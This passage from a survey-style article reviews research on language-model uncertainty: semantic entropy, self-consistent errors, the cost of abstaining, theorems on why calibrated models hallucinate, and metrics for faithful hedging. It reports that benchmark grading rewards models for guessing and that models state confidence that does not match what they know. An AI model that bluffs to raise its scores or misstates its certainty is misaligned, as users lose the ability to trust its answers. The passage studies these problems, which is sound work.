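Most later methods keep the sampling and change one of the other steps. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that semantic entropy was introduced without a proper theoretical grounding. It derives semantic entropy from the standard treatment of uncertainty in classifiers and changes how the answers are generated so that they cover more meanings. Other methods aim to use less computation. SelfCheckGPT's word-count variant only looks for the word in a sentence that occurs least often in the samples. *SelfCheck-Eval* extends this by counting words with nearly the same meaning together.

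*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes Self-Assessment, a method that returns to the model's own judgement. It turns the groups of sampled answers into the options of a multiple-choice question and measures the probability the model gives to each. The method combines the grouping used in semantic entropy with the lettered format in which Kadavath and colleagues found large models well calibrated.

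*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares several methods on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, using short answers. These are the results on one dataset:

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.769 | 0.453 |
| Semantic density | 0.760 | 0.373 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.618 | 0.290 |
| Average token entropy | 0.581 | 0.247 |

Semantic density, like semantic entropy, uses the meanings of sampled answers. These two methods were much better at separating right answers from wrong ones but had the worst calibration errors. An entropy is not a probability of being right, so anyone who wants a percentage has to convert it first. On another dataset, where the model was wrong nearly every time, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.540 and semantic density 0.535, both close to chance. The advantage of sampling therefore depends on the model knowing at least some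 of the answers.

### The same wrong answer every time

The most serious objection to semantic entropy is that it misses errors a model makes consistently, which Farquhar and colleagues set aside. If a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a model that always answers "Canberra". Yona and colleagues call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can remove them.

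In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common self-consistent errors are, meaning cases where 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's most probable answer and that answer is wrong. In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed stable or rose slightly. If this continues, sampling will miss a growing share of larger models' mistakes.

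They then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question type.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
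| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same probe, plus a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The probes in this table had trained on the other dataset, so these figures include the difficulty of transferring to a new subject.

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues identified these errors with the same kind of sampling and grouping. The more informative result is that every other method also got worse, including probes that read the model's activations. P(True) beat semantic entropy on these errors in seven of the eight comparisons, often by a wide margin. Asking the model about its answer therefore still has some value when the samples agree, which the averages in the *Nature* paper do not show.

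The best detector relied on a second model. Different models rarely repeat the same mistake: of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to the same consistent error. So Tan and colleagues gave the answer to another model, trained a probe on that model's activations as well, and combined the two scores with a weight λ:

$$\mathrm{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\mathrm{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\mathrm{other}}$$

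They chose the λ that worked best on held-out questions. For answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the best λ was 0.85 with Llama 3.1 70B as the second model and 1 with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. At 1, the detector ignored the activations of the model that had written the answer. A much larger model presumably knows more of the facts, so its probe is closer to fact-checking than to measuring the first model's uncertainty. The probe also needs graded answers for training, which semantic entropy does not.

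## Abstaining instead of guessing

When a detector gives an answer a low score, the system's simplest option is to withhold the answer and say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. This keeps some wrong answers from the user, but it also withholds every right answer that got a low score.

### The price of abstention

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many right answers a model loses by abstaining when its confidence is low. They generated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, and gave each one a confidence score. Scores for right answers came from a distribution that leans high, Beta(1.8, 1.0), and scores for wrong answers from one that leans low, Beta(1.0, 1.3). They chose these shapes to resemble scores that other researchers had measured on real models, and the resulting AUROC was 0.71. They then abstained on every answer below a cut-off and raised the cut-off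 until only 5% of all the questions got a wrong answer. This meant catching four in five of the wrong answers, which took a cut-off of about 0.71 on the original scale and also discarded 52% of the right answers.

They also give the loss for better scores, which is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and under 5% at 0.95 or above. Per 100 questions, this works out as follows.

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Abstentions | Share of given answers that are right |
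|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
| AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 88% |
| AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 92% |
| AUROC 0.95 | over 71 | 5 | under 24 | over 93% |

At 0.71, the user gets answers to 41 of the 100 questions, and one in eight of those is still wrong. Published figures for real models are closer to the second row than the last. Yona and colleagues cite 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies, and they know of no method that comes near 0.95 on questions that depend heavily on factual knowledge.

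Good calibration does not reduce the number of right answers lost by abstaining. The simulated scores went through isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy of answers that scored about the same and never reverses their order. Calibration was then nearly perfect, but the system still lost 52% of its right answers. A cut-off removes the lowest-ranked answers, so it removes the same ones if the scores change but the ranking doesn't. Calibration does make it possible to predict the error rate at each cut-off before choosing one.

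AUROC alone also does not determine how many right answers a model loses by abstaining. The hypothetical Model B introduced earlier had an AUROC of 0.875. Abstaining on its 40 low-confidence answers cuts its wrong answers from 40 to 6 and loses only 6 of its 60 right ones, because most of its mistakes are in the low-confidence group. Removing the last 6 mistakes would also remove all 54 remaining right answers. Yona and colleagues therefore want researchers to plot the whole curve of right answers kept against wrong answers given, instead of reporting only an AUROC or an expected calibration error (ECE). They point out that developers who claim to have reduced hallucinations have often only raised the confidence cut-off. A better method would keep more right answers at the same error rate. They also recommend checking for side effects, since a model tuned to refuse obscure questions can become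 evasive about familiar ones.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that avoiding wrong answers by abstaining will continue to mean withholding many correct ones, because models often lack the information needed to tell the two apart. Researchers at OpenAI have put more weight on incentives, arguing that models guess because their tests reward guessing. Better incentives could teach a model to use information it already has, but they would not help when that information is missing.

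### Why a good predictor makes things up

The incentive argument builds on a theorem about pretraining from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday.

Suppose ten training documents each state one person's birthday, and three of those people appear in only one document. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this 30% share to estimate the chance that the next document will state a birthday not seen before. A model that predicts text well should therefore put about 30% of its probability on unseen birthdays. It cannot tell which date is right for a person it has never read about, and almost all the possible dates are wrong, so almost all of that 30% goes to false statements.

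Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate. For n training documents, they prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The bound holds under these conditions:

- Each document states at most one fact, and the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
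- Everything in the training data is true.
- Possible falsehoods far outnumber facts.
- Given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A weaker version lets some be likelier than others, at the cost of a looser bound.

The third condition is demanding. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the third term of the formula is 300/364, about 0.82. The bound is therefore useless for birthdays unless more than 82% of them appear only once. A later version of the theorem, by Kalai and other colleagues, replaces this term with 2/364, about 0.005.

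Kalai and Vempala use "calibration" in an unusual sense. Their measure compares how often a model produces a statement with how often that statement appears in real text, whereas the measures discussed so far compare confidence in an answer with its accuracy. A model calibrated in their sense could make up a birthday and still contain accurate information that the birthday was a guess. Kalai and Vempala see no conflict with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that models mostly know what they know, since even an ideal model would make things up if its only goal were to predict text.

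The theorem explains fewer hallucinations than the paper's title suggests. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. References usually appear many times in the training data, so their monofact rate should be low, and Kalai and Vempala suspect that invented references have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store them. They also note that real documents, which contain many related facts, might allow a lower hallucination rate than their idealized ones. In their idealized setting, though, the bound is nearly as strong as it can be, because a simple algorithm that mostly repeats facts from its training data and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random is almost perfectly calibrated and has a hallucination rate no higher than the monofact rate.

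Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". One of their examples is a request for Kalai's birthday, to be answered only if known. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their proof turns any language model into a classifier that separates valid statements from errors, by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. With E for the number of possible errors per question and V for the number of valid responses, they show that

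$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{\max V}{\min E} - \delta$$

where δ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. Whatever makes true and false statements hard to tell apart therefore also makes a calibrated model generate errors. Missing information is one cause, as with birthdays. A poor fit between the model and the task is another. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 replied 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one.

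Neither paper concludes that hallucinations are inevitable. A system that answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would be easy to build and would never hallucinate. Pretraining does not produce such a system because it would be terrible at predicting ordinary text. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a post presenting the paper, OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

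### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about encourage guessing, because most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Even guessing a random date for someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Under this grading, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.

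"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used evaluations, including MMLU-Pro, the software test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions could lead the grader to score an honest "I don't know" below a passable response that contains a hallucination. Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

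Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and tell the model how much. Each question comes with a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to p > t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% confident expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points from answering, and a model that is 70% confident expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain.

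| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 70% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | +0.70 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −2.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a cost of 2 points for the 75% target, but their formula gives 3. At a cost of 2, answering would pay from 67% confidence.)

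Some national exams, such as India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers, and so have specialized hallucination benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues want two changes. First, the instructions should state the confidence target, because no single model can do best under every possible penalty if it isn't told which one applies. Second, mainstream evaluations should include these targets, because one more hallucination benchmark will not outweigh nine popular tests that reward guessing.

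This is a plausible account of the incentives, but the evidence for it is an argument about scoring and a survey of ten tests. Kalai and colleagues did not test whether changing the grading during training makes a model guess less. Other researchers have since tested this, with mixed results.

### Behavioural calibration

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, for any confidence target t, it answers when its chance of being right is above t and otherwise says "I don't know". Lin and colleagues had trained GPT-3 to state a probability, whereas behavioural calibration requires only the right decision at each target. An outsider can test it by comparing the shares of right and wrong answers as the target changes. Kalai and colleagues see not having to state a number as an advantage, because a statement such as "I'm 1/365 certain" is accurate but unnatural. A model can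 also respond to a high target with a vaguer claim it is surer of, such as that a birthday falls in autumn.

A user learns less from an abstention than from a stated probability, since an abstention shows only that the model's confidence is below the target. Asking again with other targets narrows the range. If a model answers when the target is 75% and abstains when it is 90%, its confidence should be between the two.

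Like ordinary calibration, behavioural calibration does not require the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The hypothetical Model A, which was 60% sure of everything and right 60% of the time, would have perfect behavioural calibration if it answered every question at targets below 60% and none at targets above. It would never help the user avoid a particular mistake.

### What post-training does to confidence

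In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a post-trained assistant was badly miscalibrated, and largely fixed this by adjusting its temperature. OpenAI published a similar result for GPT-4 in its 2023 technical report, in charts that both of Kalai's papers reprint. On a multiple-choice test, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but after reinforcement learning they no longer did. Kalai and Vempala interpret the charts as showing a trade-off, in which post-training reduced hallucinations but worsened calibration.

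Human preferences may add to the problem, because a model learns to be decisive if the people who compare responses during post-training prefer decisive ones. Yona and colleagues discuss this preference as a possible objection to making models hedge, since users may see constant doubt as incompetence. They also note that base models rarely express doubt because they learn from internet text written in an authoritative tone. Post-training therefore only has to preserve this confident style.

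Newer measurements are mixed. Yona and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found aligned models significantly more overconfident than their base versions. They link this to training that concentrates a model's probability on a few favoured responses. But Tao and colleagues found that the post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models were better calibrated than the pretrained ones.

A later experiment suggests one reason for such disagreements. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with an ordinary reward for right answers. On a hard maths test, its accuracy rose from 29% to 36% and its calibration error fell from 0.63 to 0.56. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error, which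 here comes to 92% both before and after training. Calibration therefore improved only because accuracy rose while confidence stayed about the same, so whether calibration error rises or falls can show little about how training affected a model's confidence.

### Training models to abstain

An obvious way to teach abstention is to fine-tune a model on examples where the right response is "I don't know". Yona and colleagues point out that these examples are fixed, while the correct response depends on what the model knows at that point in its training. An example that responds "I don't know" about a fact the model knows trains it to express false doubt, and an example that gives an answer the model doesn't know trains it to be falsely confident.

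Reinforcement learning avoids this because it grades the model's own current answers. Wu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Carnegie Mellon University, first tested Kalai and colleagues' proposal almost exactly as written. They drew a random confidence target for each training question, stated it and the penalty in the prompt, and rewarded the model by the rule above. The trained model abstained about equally often at every target, and it refused too much even at a target of zero, where it should always answer. Its ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as the target rose. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the constantly changing target, which made the reward noisy. This preliminary experiment on a small model does not rule the method out, but it shows that stating a penalty isn't enough to make a model adjust its answers to it.

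Their next method has the model state its confidence p with each answer, and software then withholds the answer if p is below the target. To get a reward that covers all targets at once, they rescaled the scores so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1, which leaves the best decision at each target unchanged. They then averaged the reward over all targets between 0 and 1. The model answers at targets up to p and abstains at those above, so a right answer earns

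$$\int_0^p 1\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = p + (p - p^2) = 2p - p^2$$

and a wrong answer earns −p + (p − p²) = −p². With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit the formula c − (p − c)². This is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train stated confidence. Rewarding a model for sensible abstention across all targets and rewarding it for honest probabilities turn out to be the same thing.

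The third method takes the confidence from a second network instead of a number stated by the model. Reinforcement learning often trains this network, the critic, to predict an answer's reward. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the prediction estimates the chance of being right. Wu and colleagues used it directly as the confidence, much as Kadavath and colleagues had used a value head.

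The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. The commercial models had no special training and reported a confidence when asked.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reward | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-4B, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 |
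| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.699 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 |

The small model became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones without losing accuracy, and it overtook far larger models at this. On the easier problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its AUROC reached 0.955, the level at which abstaining sacrifices almost no correct answers in Yona and colleagues' simulation. The comparison with the commercial models somewhat favours the small model because, unlike them, it had trained on maths for this purpose.

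Withholding a whole solution because of one doubtful step wastes the other steps, so Wu and colleagues also trained versions that attach a confidence to each step and highlight the uncertain ones. The training data recorded only whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying the confidences lets a model report low overall confidence without singling out any step, since ten steps at 80% give 11% overall. Taking the lowest confidence instead forces the model to put its doubt on the weakest step. This version separated correct steps from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.741 for multiplication and 0.617 for the untrained model. GPT-5 judged which steps were correct.

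Wu and colleagues then took the version trained to state its confidence in whole answers and tested it, with no further training, on SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short questions about obscure facts. Its AUROC was 0.704, up from 0.561 before the maths training, so part of the skill carried over to a very different kind of question. They describe its calibration error of 0.459 as comparable to that of Grok 4 (0.307) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.451). That description is generous, because the model got only 5.8% of the questions right and could have brought its error close to zero by saying 6% every time. The reported error implies an average stated confidence of about 52%.

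These results support both explanations of why models guess. Changing the reward greatly improved the model's confidence estimates in maths, so ordinary training had left useful information unused, as the incentive argument predicts. On obscure facts the improvement stopped at about 0.70, the low end of the range that Yona and colleagues collected, which fits their view that the information is often missing. A model can check a maths solution by going over its steps again, but a wrong birthday contains no sign that it is wrong. Yona and colleagues also cite evidence of a similar limit from researchers who trained models to confess misconduct. The training worked for deliberate violations but not for hallucinations.

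### Benchmarks that count wrong answers

Some factual benchmarks already treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. SimpleQA and its revised version from Google, SimpleQA Verified, record both the share of all questions that a model gets right and the share it gets right among those it tries to answer. The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of the two. With C right answers out of A attempts at N questions, it simplifies to

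$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{A + N}$$

An extra guess with probability p of being right adds an average of 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is above half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.6 gains by guessing whenever its confidence is above 30%. F1 therefore discourages only wild guesses, and its implicit confidence target cannot exceed 50%. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark covering 42 economically important domains, combines knowledge and reliability in its own index.

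Yona and colleagues plotted published SimpleQA Verified results for leading models and found two groups. Most models answered nearly everything and got many questions wrong. The others refused often, so they gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones. No model combined high accuracy with few errors.

Wu and colleagues' measurements on the original SimpleQA show how much models released in 2025 differed in their ability to abstain well. The researchers asked each model for an answer and its confidence in that answer, and counted a decision as correct if the confidence was at least 50% on a right answer or below 50% on a wrong one.

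| Model | Accuracy if it answers everything | AUROC of stated confidence | Correct decisions with a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.556 | 54.7% |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.664 | 55.1% |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.783 | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 29.9% | 0.748 | 54.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but its confidence was nearly useless for deciding when to abstain, and applying the cut-off changed almost nothing. GPT-5 answered fewer correctly, but its confidence was a far better guide to which answers were right. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-5, which is the wrong order for a user who wants to avoid being misled.

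Reasoning improved Claude's stated confidence, but Yona and colleagues also cite AbstentionBench (2025), a benchmark on which models that reason at length were worse at abstaining when a question had no answer. Both findings can hold because stating a confidence and deciding to stop are different abilities. Yona and colleagues suggest that training for long reasoning rewards a model for reaching some answer, which would make it less likely to give up even if its sense of its own uncertainty improved.

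Scores for factual knowledge have risen since then. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% of AA-Omniscience correctly, the best results among the models compared, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. Those figures don't show whether it got the remaining 30% of questions wrong or declined to answer them, which makes a large difference to a user. The summary also gives the share of wrong answers on ECLeKTic, a deliberately hard set of questions in 12 languages. Mythos Preview's was 12.1%, again the best of the group.

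Yona and colleagues would rather have a model mark its doubtful answers as uncertain than withhold them, so that users still get the ones that are correct. This works only if the doubt the model expresses matches its actual uncertainty.

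## Whether hedges match the model's own uncertainty

A hedge such as "I think" or "I'm not sure, but" suggests how far to trust an answer. Tao and colleagues measured how well hedges predict whether answers are right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked whether hedges match the model's own uncertainty. They argue that a model that is equally likely to give two contradictory answers should not flatly state only one of them. They call a response faithful if every claim in it sounds as certain as the model is, whether or not the claim is true.

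### Scoring one response

Suppose a user asks about Barack Obama and the model calls him an American politician, then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The score for this response takes four steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Split the response into assertions. This one has two, that Obama is an American politician and that he was born in 1961.
2. Score how decisive each assertion sounds. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to the assertion, judging only by the wording. A second model acts as the reader. It might give 1.0 to the first assertion and 0.5 to the hedged one.
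3. Ask the model the same question 20 more times and count the answers that contradict each assertion. The model's intrinsic confidence is one minus that share. If no answer contradicts the first assertion and 2 of the 20 give another birth year, the confidences are 1.0 and 0.9.
4. Compare the two scores. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the response scores 0.8.

For a response R with assertions A,

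$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}(R)} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A) - \mathrm{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

The response loses points for hedging too much, because the model nearly always says 1961. Without the hedge it would score 0.95. If the model contradicted the birth year half the time, a response that stated it without a hedge would lose points for hedging too little.

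Counting contradictions is more lenient than the grouping in semantic entropy, which treats "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" as different answers because only the second entails the first. Here they count as agreement because they don't contradict each other.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva left correctness out of their formula because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones could only be calibrated by hedging everything equally, which wouldn't help the user judge any particular answer. They argue that, in principle, a model always has information about its tendency to contradict itself.

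### The conditional score

A plain average of faithfulness over many answers would favour models that are usually sure. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1 and its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, so an average confidence of 90% would give it a score of 0.9.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model whose wording always matches its confidence scores 1. They treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedging is unrelated to its confidence, and a model that always sounds certain also scores about 0.5.

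That baseline holds for a model that never hedges, but not for every way of hedging without regard to confidence. If a model expresses the same decisiveness d in every answer, the definition gives

$$\mathrm{cMFG} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - |d - v|\bigr)\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

where v is the model's confidence. For d = 1 this is 0.5, but for d = 0.5 it is 0.75. A model that added "it's about fifty-fifty" to everything would therefore score 0.75, although its hedges would carry no information. One that picked its decisiveness at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. So a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 can come from hedging more without hedging the right answers, and the score needs to be read alongside the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

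### The first results

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of 932 factual questions. PopQA's questions are about people and works that are often obscure, while those in Natural Questions come from real users. Gemini Ultra was the judge. The table gives the range of cMFG over the five models.

| Instruction | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
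| Be less specific if unsure | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.54 |
| Hedge if unsure | 0.51–0.70 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Hedge if unsure, with examples | 0.52–0.63 | 0.53–0.57 |

With the ordinary instruction, the models did not hedge, even when their repeated answers disagreed. When asked to hedge, they sometimes did, but often in the wrong places. Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70 on PopQA, but its score fell to 0.53 when the prompt also included examples. Even in the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with confidence, so part of the improvement probably came from hedging more often.

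The judge that scored decisiveness in the 2024 method was another weak point. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that its scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings of hedging phrases, compared with 0.67 for the paper's own version. This casts doubt on the scores for hedged answers, but not on the finding that models didn't hedge unless asked.

In 2026, Yona and colleagues reported that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and concluded that the confidence models express is only weakly aligned with their intrinsic confidence. A model that sounded half-sure of everything would score higher, at 0.75.

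### Prompting for faithful hedges

*MetaFaith* covered 16 models and 10 datasets, including ones on mathematics, science and common sense. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models had average scores of 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each model and dataset raised the range to 0.50 to 0.62, and the exact wording made little difference.

Liu and colleagues then borrowed an idea from psychology, metacognition, meaning awareness and control of one's own thinking. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write instructions telling a model that it has a high sensitivity to its own certainty, along with examples of uncertain language. The instructions go in the system prompt, the standing text that a chatbot receives before the user's question, so the method requires no training and no access to the model's weights. To find out which part mattered, they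 also tested instructions with the hedging language but no mention of metacognition. These are the scores on PopQA:

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging language only | Full MetaFaith instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

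The full instructions worked best for all four models, and accuracy stayed about the same across the datasets. But between half and three-quarters of the improvement came from hedging language alone, and no score exceeded 0.75. The scores can't show whether the metacognitive wording helped models notice their uncertainty or made them hedge more.

Liu and colleagues also tested methods designed to make confidence match accuracy. Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model set out relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, reduced cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. Temperature scaling raised cMFG in 8 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5. Liu and colleagues concluded that matching confidence to accuracy does not ensure that a model expresses its own confidence faithfully.

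### Training on the model's own disagreements

Fine-tuning produced larger gains. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) introduced Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which builds training data from the model's own samples. For each of 5,654 PopQA questions, they drew ten answers from the model and estimated the confidence of each by checking how many of the others contradicted it. They then translated the confidence into a phrase, based on research into how people interpret such phrases. For example, an answer with a confidence between 55% and 70% got "likely", and one above 90% got "certain".

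The researchers added the hedging phrase to the end of the answer or had another model work it into the sentence, then fine-tuned the original model on the results. This required no graded answers, and because the researchers changed only the hedges, the training did not encourage the model to change its factual claims. After training, a model hedges as it writes, without first sampling ten answers. The table shows cMFG on PopQA questions that were not in the training data.

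| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, phrase at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, phrase woven in | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The 13-billion-parameter model kept most of its gain on questions from other sources, scoring 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and the range of answers it gave to a question barely changed.

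These results are better evidence of faithful hedging than the prompting results. Eikema and colleagues report how often the 13-billion-parameter model used each phrase on PopQA. If it had used the same mix of phrases at random, its cMFG would have been about 0.63, taking each phrase to mean the middle of its range. It scored 0.78, so its hedges followed its confidence to a considerable extent.

The hedges are less helpful than the scores suggest. The trained model used "impossible" for 34% of the PopQA questions and "almost impossible" for another 20%. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original model named Bruce Beresford without hedging, while the trained model replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director. The second reply reflects the model's uncertainty more accurately, but a person in the same position would say "I don't know" or give a few candidates. The training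 teaches the model to attach a probability to whichever answer it produces, even one it gives less than 10% of the time.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and users often take these as a sign of careful thought. The usual test does not suit them because two samples of the same reasoning may have different steps in a different order. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, therefore scored each step and averaged over the whole chain. They estimated the model's internal confidence in three ways:

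- from its hidden states, the activations inside the network, combined with token probabilities and carried forward from step to step;
- from the token probabilities alone;
- from resampling, by keeping all the earlier steps, generating ten continuations and counting how many agreed with the original step.

Gani and colleagues tested seven models on mathematics, science, law and multi-step reasoning. A reasoning model's confidence often stays within a narrow range, so some of the ten bins in the standard score can be empty, which makes the score unstable. The same problem may also partly explain the very low scores that Liu and colleagues found for Fact-and-Reflection. Gani and colleagues therefore used a modified score that covers only each model's confidence range, so 0.5 is no longer the natural baseline. Qwen2.5-7B, a model without reasoning training, scored 0.91 on mathematics because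 it nearly always sounded certain and its internal confidence was nearly always high.

The three measures of confidence often disagreed about the same text. The correlation between how decisive a chain sounded and the model's confidence was 0.63 when confidence was measured by token probabilities and 0.10 when measured by resampling. The researchers conclude that a model may not have one uncertainty signal that it could put into words.

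Their most informative experiment compared two models before and after fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on a set of graduate-level questions, with confidence measured from hidden states:

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Modified cMFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning-trained | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
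| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning-trained | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

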